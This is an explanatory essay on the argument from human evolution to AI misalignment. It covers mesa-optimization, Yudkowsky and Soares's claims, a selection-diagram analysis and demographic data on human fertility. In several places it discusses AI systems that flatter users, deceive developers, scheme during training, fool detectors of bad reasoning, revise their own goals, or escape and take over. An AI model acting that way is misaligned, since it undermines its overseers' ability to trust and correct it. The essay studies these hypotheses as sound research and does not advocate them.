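# The analogy between human evolution and gradient descent, drawn as a causal diagram

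## What is the argument from human evolution to AI misalignment?

The argument from human evolution to AI misalignment is an argument by analogy. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet the humans it produced do not mainly want to spread their genes. They want food, sex, friends and standing, they love their children, and when they can enjoy some of these things without leaving more descendants, many do. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that AI systems trained to score well on some measure will likewise come to want something else. Such a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended is usually called misalignment. The human half of the argument appeared in a 2007 essay, researchers gave the argument a technical vocabulary in 2019, and a popular book devoted a chapter to it in September 2025.

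### Two processes and what they reward

*The Nature of Natural Selection* (Futuyma, 2004) defines natural selection as differential reproductive success. Without any foresight, some variants in a population leave more offspring than others, so their genes make up a larger share of the next generation. Survival matters only because an organism has to reach breeding age to reproduce.

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how far an organism's behaviour spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and through those of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a sister in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. If a woman carries a genetic variant, there is a 50 per cent chance that her sister also carries it, so her sister's child counts half as much as her own.

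Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Developers run the network on a batch of examples and compute a loss, a number that rises as the outputs get worse. The algorithm then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces it. This process repeats with new batches, billions of times according to *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

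In both processes, the criterion is what the process rewards (reproductive success in evolution, low loss or high reward in AI training), and the carrier is what it changes and passes on (the genome in evolution, the weights in AI training). A motivation is an internal pattern that favours actions expected to bring about a certain result. A thing can meet a criterion without having any motivation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, whose designers chose its shape because it keeps water in, though nothing inside the cap aims at that. Most plants likewise reproduce without any motivation to do so. Humans do have motivations, and the argument depends on how these relate to the criterion.

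Sucralose and contraception are the standard examples. Early humans who enjoyed sweet tastes ate more energy-rich food and survived more often, so the enjoyment spread. But it was a response to the taste rather than the energy. Modern humans invented sucralose and buy it because it tastes sweet but contains no energy. Sexual pleasure likewise does not depend on whether conception is possible, and people who understand reproduction still use contraception. Someone who wanted only inclusive genetic fitness would avoid sucralose when short of food and would want sex only when it could help spread her genes.

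Sweetness in this story is a proxy, something that correlated with the criterion while the process was shaping the organism and that the organism came to want for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues describe the general pattern with a small causal graph, in which some event, such as eating ripe fruit, increases both what the agent wants and what the process rewards. As long as that event is the main way for the agent to get what it wants, its behaviour scores well on the criterion. Sucralose adds a second way, which provides sweetness without the calories. The result is divergence, in which the agent's motivations stop matching the criterion when circumstances change.

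### How the argument developed

*Thou Art Godshatter* discusses only humans. Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not produce creatures that care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, and answers that rewards evolved before complex reasoning did. A distant ancestor's brain could not work out that a child who eats fat in autumn will live through the winter, but genes could build a brain that finds fat rewarding. A simple brain could learn from such rewards because they were closely tied to behaviour, though they were only distantly correlated with fitness. By the time brains could follow long chains of reasoning, the rewards were already in place, and people reasoned about how to get more of them. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

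Hubinger and colleagues carried the point over to machine learning. Their subject is the mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on some objective represented inside it. They call the criterion of training the base objective and the objective inside the network the mesa-objective, and they summarise the relation between the two as follows:

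$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, or way of acting. The network adopts the policy that does best by its mesa-objective (the right-hand expression), and training selects the weights whose policy does best by the base objective (the left-hand one). Training scores only the policy, not the mesa-objective, so two networks with different mesa-objectives that behave alike in training receive the same score. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then work equally well. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a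 door.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration in that paper. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They give separate reasons for expecting proxies, including that training data usually fit many objectives besides the intended one and that a proxy saves computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation.

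Yudkowsky gave the analogy far more weight in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. He treats humans as the only observed case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and notes that this intelligence did not pursue what the process rewarded. He also draws on the timing. In his rough chronology, farming came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even farming did not break the link with fitness. Contraception and much else came later, within a period that was very short by the standards of natural selection.

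Yudkowsky also offers a theoretical reason. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and does worse as a result, so both evolution and gradient descent keep correcting how beliefs are formed. Nothing comparable corrects a motivation that matches the selection criterion in every situation met so far but departs from it elsewhere. He concludes that skill carries over to new situations better than the intended goal does. This argument applies to selection in general, so if it holds, human evolution is only an example of it.

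Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presents this argument to a general audience. The *IABIED Book Review* retells the chapter's central story, in which two aliens try to predict what evolved humans will want. One expects them to care about inclusive genetic fitness and to eat and mate only to increase it. The other, who turns out to be right, expects them to have a collection of drives that correlate with fitness, and to keep following those drives even after they learn what fitness is.

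*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, makes the step from biology to AI most explicitly. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to hoard nuts. A squirrel that hoarded as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed would need a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors would have had to survive many winters before any such brain existed. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that gradient descent similarly reinforces whichever internal mechanism most easily improves behaviour at that moment. They suggest that chatbots flatter their users because training often rewarded flattery, which left something like an urge to flatter where the developers wanted a concern for the user's good. This is a conjecture about what goes on inside the network, since a system with no such urge could also flatter users if it had merely learned which replies tend to follow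 which prompts.

### The premises and three conclusions

None of these authors sets the argument out in numbered form. Put together from their writings, it runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want proxies of that criterion, and in modern circumstances they pursue the proxies at the expense of fitness.
3. Therefore a process that selects for X need not yield something that wants X (possibility).
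4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that mattered: it selects on outward performance, and it keeps whatever internal mechanism delivers that performance.
5. AI systems will act in circumstances unlike their training, with options they did not have there.
6. Therefore AI training will usually produce divergence (expectation).
7. Developers will find some of the divergent motivations hard to spot.
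8. They will find some of them hard to patch.
9. Some will appear only late, when the system is already very capable.
10. Therefore, in very capable systems, the divergence will be large and nobody will be able to correct it (severity).

One real case is enough to show that optimization can produce a system whose goals differ from the objective it was selected for, and the differences between genes and weights do not affect this. Whether humans diverged from fitness, and how far, is disputed, but the possibility does not depend on the human case, because the red doors example shows it without any biology.

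To say that we should expect misalignment is to make a claim about how often it occurs, and one case is weak evidence for that claim unless gradient descent resembles evolution in the features that produced the result. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Hubinger and colleagues offer some support that does not rely on evolution. They argue that when training data cannot distinguish the intended objective from the alternatives, most of the objectives that fit the data are wrong. But the number of alternatives determines the odds only if training has no strong bias towards the intended objective. Their analysis also concerns networks that search for ways to achieve an internal objective, and they stress that many networks do not do this.

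### What severity adds

On a sympathetic reading, chapter 4 of the book uses the analogy, along with a series of examples from AI systems, to support the claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well. Yudkowsky and Soares call the odd effects in that link "complications". If complications exist, alignment is not trivial and a careless developer would probably fail. A careful developer might still find and fix each one, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that if all of them showed up early and had easy solutions, the only danger would be fools building the AI. Retellings of the book often confuse whether to expect complications with how severe they would be, as though contraception by itself showed that AI will escape correction.

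The seventh and eighth premises close off part of that escape. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argues that developers can score what a system does but have no general method for checking what it wants, and that a system which understood its position could behave well to deceive them. He also expects training against bad behaviour in a harmless test setting to produce fixes that fail outside it. Training a network against a detector of undesirable thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours ones the detector misses. Together with the complications, these difficulties make alignment hard to some intermediate degree, which depends on how difficult the worst complications are to detect and fix. More research and better tools could then be enough to achieve alignment.

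The argument needs the ninth premise to get from there to severity. Some complications may affect behaviour only after a system has done a great deal of thinking and learning, others only after it has examined and revised its own preferences, and others only after AI systems have built further AI systems. The book's supplement discusses self-revision in two places. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* starts from the fact that people question their own values and sometimes try to change them. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* Yudkowsky and Soares infer that early success in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" once the AI reflects and finds that it prefers other goals.

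*AGI Ruin* roughly estimates that half of the problems of very capable systems would first appear after the systems had begun deliberately deceiving their developers. This assumes that deception itself appears about midway among those problems, which Yudkowsky presents as a guess. He adds that a system can seriously consider overpowering its developers only when it expects to succeed, so no earlier test presents quite the same choice. If a mistake comes to light only at that stage, the developers get no second attempt, and a fault that was already hard to correct becomes impossible to correct.

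Of these added premises, human history supports only the one that misalignment appears late, and only loosely. An observer of early humans would have seen people eating, mating and raising children, with little to suggest that sucralose or the contraceptive pill would follow. But nobody was inspecting early humans for stray motivations or trying to remove them, so their history can't show that misalignment is hard to spot or patch. The case for those two premises has to come from AI itself, and here the philosopher William MacAskill objects that developers, unlike evolution, can watch the systems they train and correct them.

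Severity also includes the claim that the divergence will be large, which none of the three added premises establishes. A fault can be hidden, hard to correct and slow to appear, and still be one that people could live with. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue for a large divergence on the grounds that very few of the goals a mind could have are compatible with human flourishing. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe and romantic love to the mating patterns of our ancestors. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds that AI training lacks that history and works by a different method, so they would not expect it to produce friendship even in a simulated tribe. They thus use the similarities between evolution and AI training to predict that proxies will form, and the differences to predict that those proxies will be alien to us.

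## How can a causal diagram mark where evolution and AI training differ?

The argument's fourth premise is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that mattered for humans. Both sides accept that the two processes differ in many other respects, so pointing out that weights are not genes does little to weaken the argument. They disagree about which differences change the conclusion.

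The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a short list of candidates. His subject is scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. To prompt intuitions about it, he imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting natural selection run for a vastly longer time. The people who came to dominate might value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake. They might instead value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible, or pursue fitness only as a way to gain power for their other values. Carlsmith then warns that the comparison with AI training involves many confounding variables, and he names these:

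- Evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. It does not select the values themselves.
- Culture accumulates in human populations, and ideas and customs undergo a selection of their own, which he calls memetic.
- Humans have no clear counterpart to the chance that an AI system might later have to escape or take over.

The list ends with "and so on". Carlsmith suggests bringing the comparison closer to machine learning by imagining that evolution selects whole brains that already have the concepts needed to represent fitness. He says it would be even better to imagine that evolution had selected brains from the start, since human values might then have been quite different by the time anyone understood evolution. He has no firm view about which kind of person would win out.

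Each item on such a list is a reason the analogy might fail, but the list does not show how much of the argument would fail as a result. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, find the same weakness in the literature on generalising from experiments. It consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong when researchers apply a result somewhere new. Researchers rarely state the assumptions that would justify doing so. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect this is because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. They developed selection diagrams to write those assumptions down.

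### How selection diagrams work

In a causal diagram, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Every variable has a mechanism, which is a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from chance factors outside the diagram. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct influence.

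A selection diagram describes two settings with a single set of nodes and arrows. Researchers have a finding in one setting, the source, and would like to use it in the other, the target. An extra node, called an S-node or difference mark, points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two. The S-node works like a switch that selects which setting the diagram describes. This sense of "selection" is unrelated to natural selection.

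*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), an early statement of the method, calls for a mark wherever a discrepancy exists. The 2014 paper calls for one wherever a discrepancy might exist, so a suspicion is enough. Leaving a mark out amounts to claiming that the mechanism is the same in both settings, and that claim needs justification. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) compares these claims to the missing arrows in an ordinary causal diagram, which also represent assumptions that an inference relies on. If every variable has a mark, the settings share no known mechanism and nothing learned in the source helps with the target.

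Their standard example is a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles, whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Suppose that 0.2 of the treated younger people recover and 0.6 of the treated older people do. If Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If New York is 25 per cent younger and 75 per cent older, the rate there would be 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.50. The general formula is:

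$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk stands for the target. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x rather than observing who chooses it. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. A causal finding is transportable if researchers can compute it for the target from what they know about the source, including its experiments, and from observations of the target.

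The formula is valid only if researchers have observed z, the treatment does not affect z, and no open path in the diagram connects a difference mark to the outcome once they know z and set the treatment. In this example the only mark points at age. Drawing none at recovery means assuming that New Yorkers respond to the treatment just as people of the same age in Los Angeles do.

A variation on the example shows why the position of the mark matters. Suppose the researchers never recorded age, only language skills, which rise with age but have no effect on recovery. They find that skills differ between the cities. The Los Angeles figure of 0.40 applies to New York unchanged if the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, but not if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the researchers need to know which mechanism produced the difference.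 How striking a difference between evolution and AI training looks is likewise a poor guide to how much it matters.

### When the outcome has a mark

If the mark points at recovery itself, age and treatment may affect recovery differently in New York. The true figures there could be 0.7 and 0.1, and no measurement in Los Angeles could rule that out. Reweighting the Los Angeles figures does not help, because those figures may not apply in New York.

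Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example of this has only a treatment, an outcome and a mark on the outcome. Researchers then get the answer entirely from the target, by observing how often the outcome follows the treatment there. This works only if no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and how they fare. If one does, even combining experiments in the source with observations in the target is not enough.

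Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two imaginary worlds. In both, people who choose for themselves take the treatment if a hidden coin toss lands heads and decline it if it lands tails. In the source, the outcome occurs in both worlds whenever the treatment and the coin disagree, as when an experimenter treats someone who tossed tails. In the target, the outcome occurs whenever they agree in the first world, and always in the second. The treatment and the coin always agree when people choose for themselves, so anyone observing the target sees the outcome every time in either world. Only an experiment in the target could tell the worlds apart. If an experimenter treated everyone there, the outcome would occur for half of them in the first world and all of them in the second.

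Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis because they let every variable change the size of an effect in any way. They note that further inferences become possible if, for example, some relationships are monotonic. If we knew that the difference between the cities could only raise recovery rates in New York, the Los Angeles figures would at least give a minimum for New York.

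### One diagram for both processes

Nobody appears to have published a selection diagram of the evolution analogy. The one below combines claims that the argument's proponents and critics have made separately. Human evolution is the source and AI training is the target. The criterion and the environment in which shaping takes place influence the carrier. The carrier and later learning together produce motivations, which lead to behaviour in a new environment. That behaviour then influences the criterion in the next round.

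| Variable | In human evolution | In AI training | Difference mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (C) | Reproductive success | Loss or reward | Feedback mark, from the second round on |
| Shaping environment (E) | The conditions in which ancestors lived and bred | Training data and tasks | None |
| Carrier (K) | The genome | The weights | Pressure mark |
| Later learning (L) | A lifetime's learning | Learning in context or from stored memory | None |
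| Motivations (M) | Wants such as sweet food, sex and standing | Internal patterns that favour actions for their expected results | Inheritance mark |
| New environment (N) | Modern life, with sucralose and contraception | Use outside training, with options that training lacked | None |
| Behaviour (B) | What people do there | What the system does there | None |

The feedback forms a loop, since behaviour affects the criterion and the criterion eventually affects behaviour. Selection diagrams do not allow loops, because a variable in a loop would be one of its own causes. The solution is to unroll the loop over time, giving each variable a separate copy for each round. Behaviour in round 1 then points at the criterion in round 2, and no arrow points backwards. A round is a generation in evolution and a training run in AI development. With t for the round, and each U for chance factors outside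 the diagram, the mechanisms are:

$$K_t = f_K(K_{t-1}, C_t, E_t, U_K), \qquad M_t = f_M(K_t, L_t, U_M)$$

$$B_t = f_B(M_t, N_t, U_B), \qquad C_{t+1} = f_C(C_t, B_t, U_C)$$

The pressure mark points at the carrier because the rule f_K may differ between evolution and AI training. Natural selection changes the genome through differences in how many offspring organisms leave, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight. The rule includes the carrier's earlier value because each generation inherits its genome from the last, and developers often start a new training run from existing weights.

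The inheritance mark points at motivations, and so concerns f_M, the route from carrier to motivations. It is called inheritance because the difference lies in how much of a finished mind comes with the carrier. A genome has to build a brain, which then spends a lifetime learning, whereas the weights already make up the network that acts.

The feedback mark points at the next round's criterion. Behaviour can change what evolution favours, as when farming altered which traits helped people leave descendants, but nobody was checking the results against what they intended. AI developers can do that and then rewrite the reward.

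A mark's effect on the argument depends on its position. The inheritance mark points at the outcome in dispute, which is whether motivations diverge from the criterion. While it stays there, we cannot learn from human history alone how likely divergence is in AI systems, however well we understand that history. We need evidence from AI systems, or we have to show that the difference in inheritance does not affect this outcome or pushes it in only one direction.

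If the pressure mark were the only one, reweighting could in principle deal with it. The carrier comes after the treatment, which here is shaping by a given criterion, so the earlier formula does not apply directly. Pearl and Bareinboim have a version for such variables, which in this case would read:

$$P^*(m \mid do(c)) = \sum_k P(m \mid do(c), k)\,P^*(k \mid do(c))$$

To estimate the chance of divergence in AI training, we would take the chance of divergence for each kind of carrier, k, from evolution, multiply it by the frequency of that kind in AI training, and add the results. But the carriers are genomes in evolution and weights in AI training, so the two settings share no value of k. The sum makes sense only if we describe carriers more coarsely, in terms that fit both settings, such as whether the carrier encodes the criterion or a proxy. Any such description might leave out what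 makes genomes and weights lead to different motivations.

The feedback mark points at a variable that comes after the first round's motivations, so it has no effect on them, but it matters in every later round. It therefore has little bearing on whether a single training run produces divergence, but it matters a lot for the severity conclusion, which is that divergence persists and grows. None of the marks affects the possibility conclusion, which needs only one real case.

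Leaving a variable unmarked also involves assumptions. Taken literally, the savannah and a collection of internet text are different shaping environments, so Pearl and Bareinboim's rule would require a mark there. We can omit it only by describing the environment more abstractly, as one in which some proxy was correlated with the criterion. The new environment then counts as the same in both settings if it offers ways to obtain the proxy without the criterion. The argument's fifth premise is that AI systems will meet such options, and a critic who doubts it should add a mark.

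A fuller diagram would also have an arrow from the carrier directly to behaviour. Genomes and weights produce skills and reflexes as well as motivations, so without that arrow we risk attributing every odd behaviour of an AI system to an odd motivation.

### Where earlier comparisons fit

These marks cover only part of Carlsmith's list. The inheritance mark shows that evolution selects genomes and not values. Culture requires an extra arrow, from the behaviour of one generation to the later learning of the next, and probably a mark on later learning too. The chance to escape or take over belongs to the new environment, as an option that humans never had in relation to natural selection. An AI system that expected such a chance might also behave differently during training, which would require still more arrows. Carlsmith observes that the human case at most illustrates a learned goal that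 differs from the rewarded one. It does not illustrate scheming, because few people have had as many children as possible in order to gain power for their values later. Scheming cannot replace divergence as the outcome in this diagram, since human history offers little data on it.

Other writers separated some of the same mechanisms earlier. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an inner algorithm, which acts, from an outer one, which edits it. In a system that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm turns screen pixels into moves, and the outer one is a learning algorithm that improves it. In humans, the inner algorithm is the brain's and the outer one is natural selection. Drawn as a diagram, this distinction has an arrow from process to product, but it puts the carrier and the mind it builds in a single box, so the inheritance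 mark has no separate place.

The pressure mark corresponds to a question in *genes did misalignment first*, which compares gradient descent with natural selection and cites Oly Sourbut's conditions under which the two would turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Quintin Pope accepts an analogy only between processes that share enough causal structure. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that human capabilities grew suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. He is disputing a claim about capabilities, which would need a different outcome variable. The closest published graph is probably in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but it covers only the AI side. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits how reflection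 and deliberation affect an AI's motivations.

### Limits of the diagram

The probabilities in the transport formulas describe many cases, but human evolution happened only once. The billions of people who use contraception or sweeteners are not independent tests of what natural selection produces, because they inherited their motivations from common ancestors. Other species offer further cases, but the argument concerns minds that can reason about their own goals, and Yudkowsky treats humans as the only observed example of a general intelligence.

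The human evidence is also almost entirely observational, because nobody can rerun human evolution with a different criterion, or with the same criterion and a different way of building brains. Developers, by contrast, can train a network, change one thing and train it again. Pearl and Bareinboim designed their method for the opposite situation, where researchers can experiment in the source but only observe the target. For AI systems that already exist, even a perfect transport formula would therefore apply weaker evidence to a setting where stronger evidence is available. The human case would be most useful for future systems that nobody can yet test, but the mechanisms of those systems are also the hardest to describe in a diagram.

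The method needs prior knowledge of where the two settings may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that researchers may be unsure of the diagram's structure and may have missed hidden common causes. This is a bigger problem for the evolution analogy than for a medical trial, because age means the same in Los Angeles and New York, but "criterion" may not mean the same for a population of apes and a neural network. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that what evolution selects for keeps changing, whereas developers training an image classifier would always select for classifying pictures the way they want. The essay concludes that, so far as the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. Someone could reply that reproductive success was the criterion throughout and that only the traits which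 led to it changed. The diagram can represent either view, by putting the changes in the criterion or in the shaping environment, but it can't be used to decide between them.

A more serious disagreement is over which human process corresponds to AI training. The essay *the evolution argument sucks* admits to having no better analogy, but a commenter on it proposes comparing gradient descent with the brain's reward circuitry during a single lifetime, and an AI system's motivations with the values a person learns. On this view, the weights correspond to the connections in a brain, which start locally random and change by a local rule through prediction and reward. The commenter holds that this comparison is closer to how language models learn and does not lead to the same conclusions as the evolutionary one, though experiments on language models would be more relevant than either. In a selection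 diagram, this proposal would change the source as well as the marks. The criterion would be what the brain finds rewarding, so a person who uses contraception and enjoys sex would no longer be a clear case of divergence.

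## Did humans diverge from fitness, and by which pathway?

The argument's second premise is that humans came to want proxies of inclusive genetic fitness and now pursue them at its expense. Writers who dispute this premise often measure different things from those who defend it. Some look at what people want, some at how many descendants people leave compared with how many they could, and some at the size of the human population. What people want differs from fitness, though by less than the contraception example suggests. People in rich countries leave far fewer descendants than they could, but the human population has grown to a size that no other great ape has approached.

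### What people want

Almost nobody wants inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake. In a comment on Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Steven Byrnes observes that most people don't know what it is. Many who do know, and who realise that donating eggs or sperm would increase it, still don't donate. Some men do go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation, sometimes unpaid and sometimes illegally, so human brains can evidently produce something close to a desire for fitness.

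Wanting children is much more common. In his 2023 essay on genetic fitness, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala points out that a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, since newborns die if nobody looks after them. Parents could also limit their families through infanticide long before modern contraception. Citing a book on the anthropology of childhood, Sotala reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, kill about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. People must therefore have had a separate desire to have children and care for them. Most still do; in a 2022 study Sotala cites, 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

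On Sotala's account, evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them against one another. This weighing favours small families where children are a burden, as among foragers, and large ones where children can work, as on farms. Sotala draws on the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that modern society is more like the forager case. If so, small families result from the same evolved weighing, not from a breakdown of it. This may explain why modern people want few children, but it does not settle whether having few still serves fitness.

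Wanting children is also different from wanting fitness. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers*, imagines children who give up their genomes, and expects that their parents would still love them. As long as every child carries its parents' genes, the two motivations lead to much the same behaviour, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" did in the maze. Soares expects strong optimization to exaggerate this small mismatch, because the best outcomes by two similar measures are often very different.

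### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala also makes a more basic objection, that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the target of selection. His example is a breeder who prefers light-coloured moths. The breeder's 100 moths carry 120 light copies of a colour gene and 80 dark copies. The breeder lets a larger share of the lighter moths breed, and each moth that breeds contributes 100 reproductive cells. The 120 light copies become 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the 80 dark copies become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These figures measure how much the breeder favoured lightness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds selected the moths by eating some of them.

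Selection can even reverse which traits it favours. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote, each of which takes energy to produce. Once every surviving bacterium has the antidote, the toxin no longer helps, and bacteria that stop making it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too, and after it disappears, selection favours the toxin again. Sotala concludes that people still pursue the particular things evolution favoured in them, such as caring for their offspring.

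The commenter leogao accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, by contrast, a colour spreads only when it helps moths survive and reproduce, so the changing targets all track reproduction. AI training can have changing targets too. A tactic may help a Go-playing program against weak opponents and hurt it against stronger ones later, though the criterion is always winning. Leogao adds that the evolution argument doesn't require people to have acquired new drives, only that the effects of old drives on reproduction have changed.

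Sotala accepts this weaker version of the argument, in which a motivation persists but its consequences change by an unknown amount. He objects to a stronger version, in which human behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured and AI systems will by default diverge just as far. Leogao replies that old drives can produce very new behaviour when people use reasoning to find ways to satisfy them. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient. For nearly all of history nobody could act on them by eradicating a disease, but within a few generations people had eradicated smallpox.

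Even if humans have kept the traits that selection favoured, that would be limited comfort to AI developers. A chatbot that flatters users because training rewarded flattery has also kept a favoured trait, but it still isn't what its developers wanted.

### How many descendants people leave

In 1986, Daniel Vining drew evolutionary biologists' attention to the demographic side of the question by observing that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children (Liu and Lummaa 2013). *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that behavioural ecologists then largely assumed that people in such societies were not maximising fitness, and neglected to study them partly for that reason.

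The assumption could have been wrong. Parents with few children can give each of them more schooling and more money, and if those advantages last, a small family might eventually produce more descendants than a large one. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used registers to trace all of these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, and estimated each person's long-run fitness as:

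$$F = \sum_j r_j\, v_j$$

The sum runs over a person's living descendants. For each descendant j, v is the number of further children expected at that descendant's age, and r is the relatedness to the original person, which is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and so on. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children adds 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4.

Small families brought social advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, people from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other early circumstances. Most of these advantages were still visible, though weaker, among great-grandchildren of the original parents, but they did not lead to more descendants. Cohort members who had more children had more great-grandchildren and higher estimated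 fitness. Both rose almost linearly with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness. Goodman and her colleagues conclude that low fertility increases descendants' social success but reduces their number.

This is strong evidence about Sweden, with some limits. The calculation includes only direct descendants, but nieces and nephews also matter to inclusive fitness. The data are observational, so people who had many children may have differed in other ways. But the study found no delayed benefit large enough to offset having fewer children, and it covered enough generations that one ought to have appeared.

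Having fewer children may have been better for fitness in the past than it is now. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare, and found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and how those children fared. In such conditions, a parent who stopped early may have lost little or no fitness. This makes it harder to explain modern small families by the way foragers weighed the number of children against each child's prospects. Modern parents may still weigh the two in the same way, but in Sweden having fewer children no longer led to more surviving descendants.

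*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found a similar pattern in 409,629 British people of European ancestry. For each person, the researchers computed 33 polygenic scores, each of which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. They then compared the scores with how many children people had relative to others born in the same year. After they weighted the data to correct for who volunteers for such studies, 23 of the scores were clearly associated with number of children. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health went with fewer children. The researchers found no trade-off across two generations, as people from larger families tended to have slightly more children themselves.

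The associations are small, and their direction varies. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites population-wide records of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, in which men with higher ability scores at conscription had more children. Natural selection also continues. In twentieth-century Estonia, it favoured women who had their first child early, most strongly among those with only primary education, according to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*.

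In the long run, this selection could close the gap. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* models how fertility recovers after a sudden environmental change reduces it. People with heritable tendencies towards larger families leave more descendants, which gradually raises fertility. The paper interpreted a rise in fertility in rich countries at the time as the start of such a recovery. The forecast holds only if the environment stays much the same for generations. Even if fertility did recover, selection would be correcting a divergence that had already happened.

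### How numerous the species became

Cannell measures human fitness by the number of copies of human genes. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. He argues that people reshaped the world in pursuit of proxies and still produced an enormous number of gene copies, so the mismatch between proxies and fitness can have done little net harm. In his view, failure would mean extinction or something near it. He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should find traces of earlier intelligent species, such as ruined cities.

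The missing ruins are weak evidence, because intelligence may be too rare to have left any. Cannell also accepts that we would not exist if our own ancestors had failed in this way.

The commenter TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their absolute number. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 0.1 more children than non-carriers, but the gene's spread gradually lowers everyone's total by one child. If non-carriers had 2.2 children at the start, the gene will still spread until everyone carries it, even though the average will then be 1.3 and the population will be shrinking. Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, and that organisms evolve defences against harmful genes. TekhneMakre accepts this but thinks humans evolved almost entirely through selection within a species.

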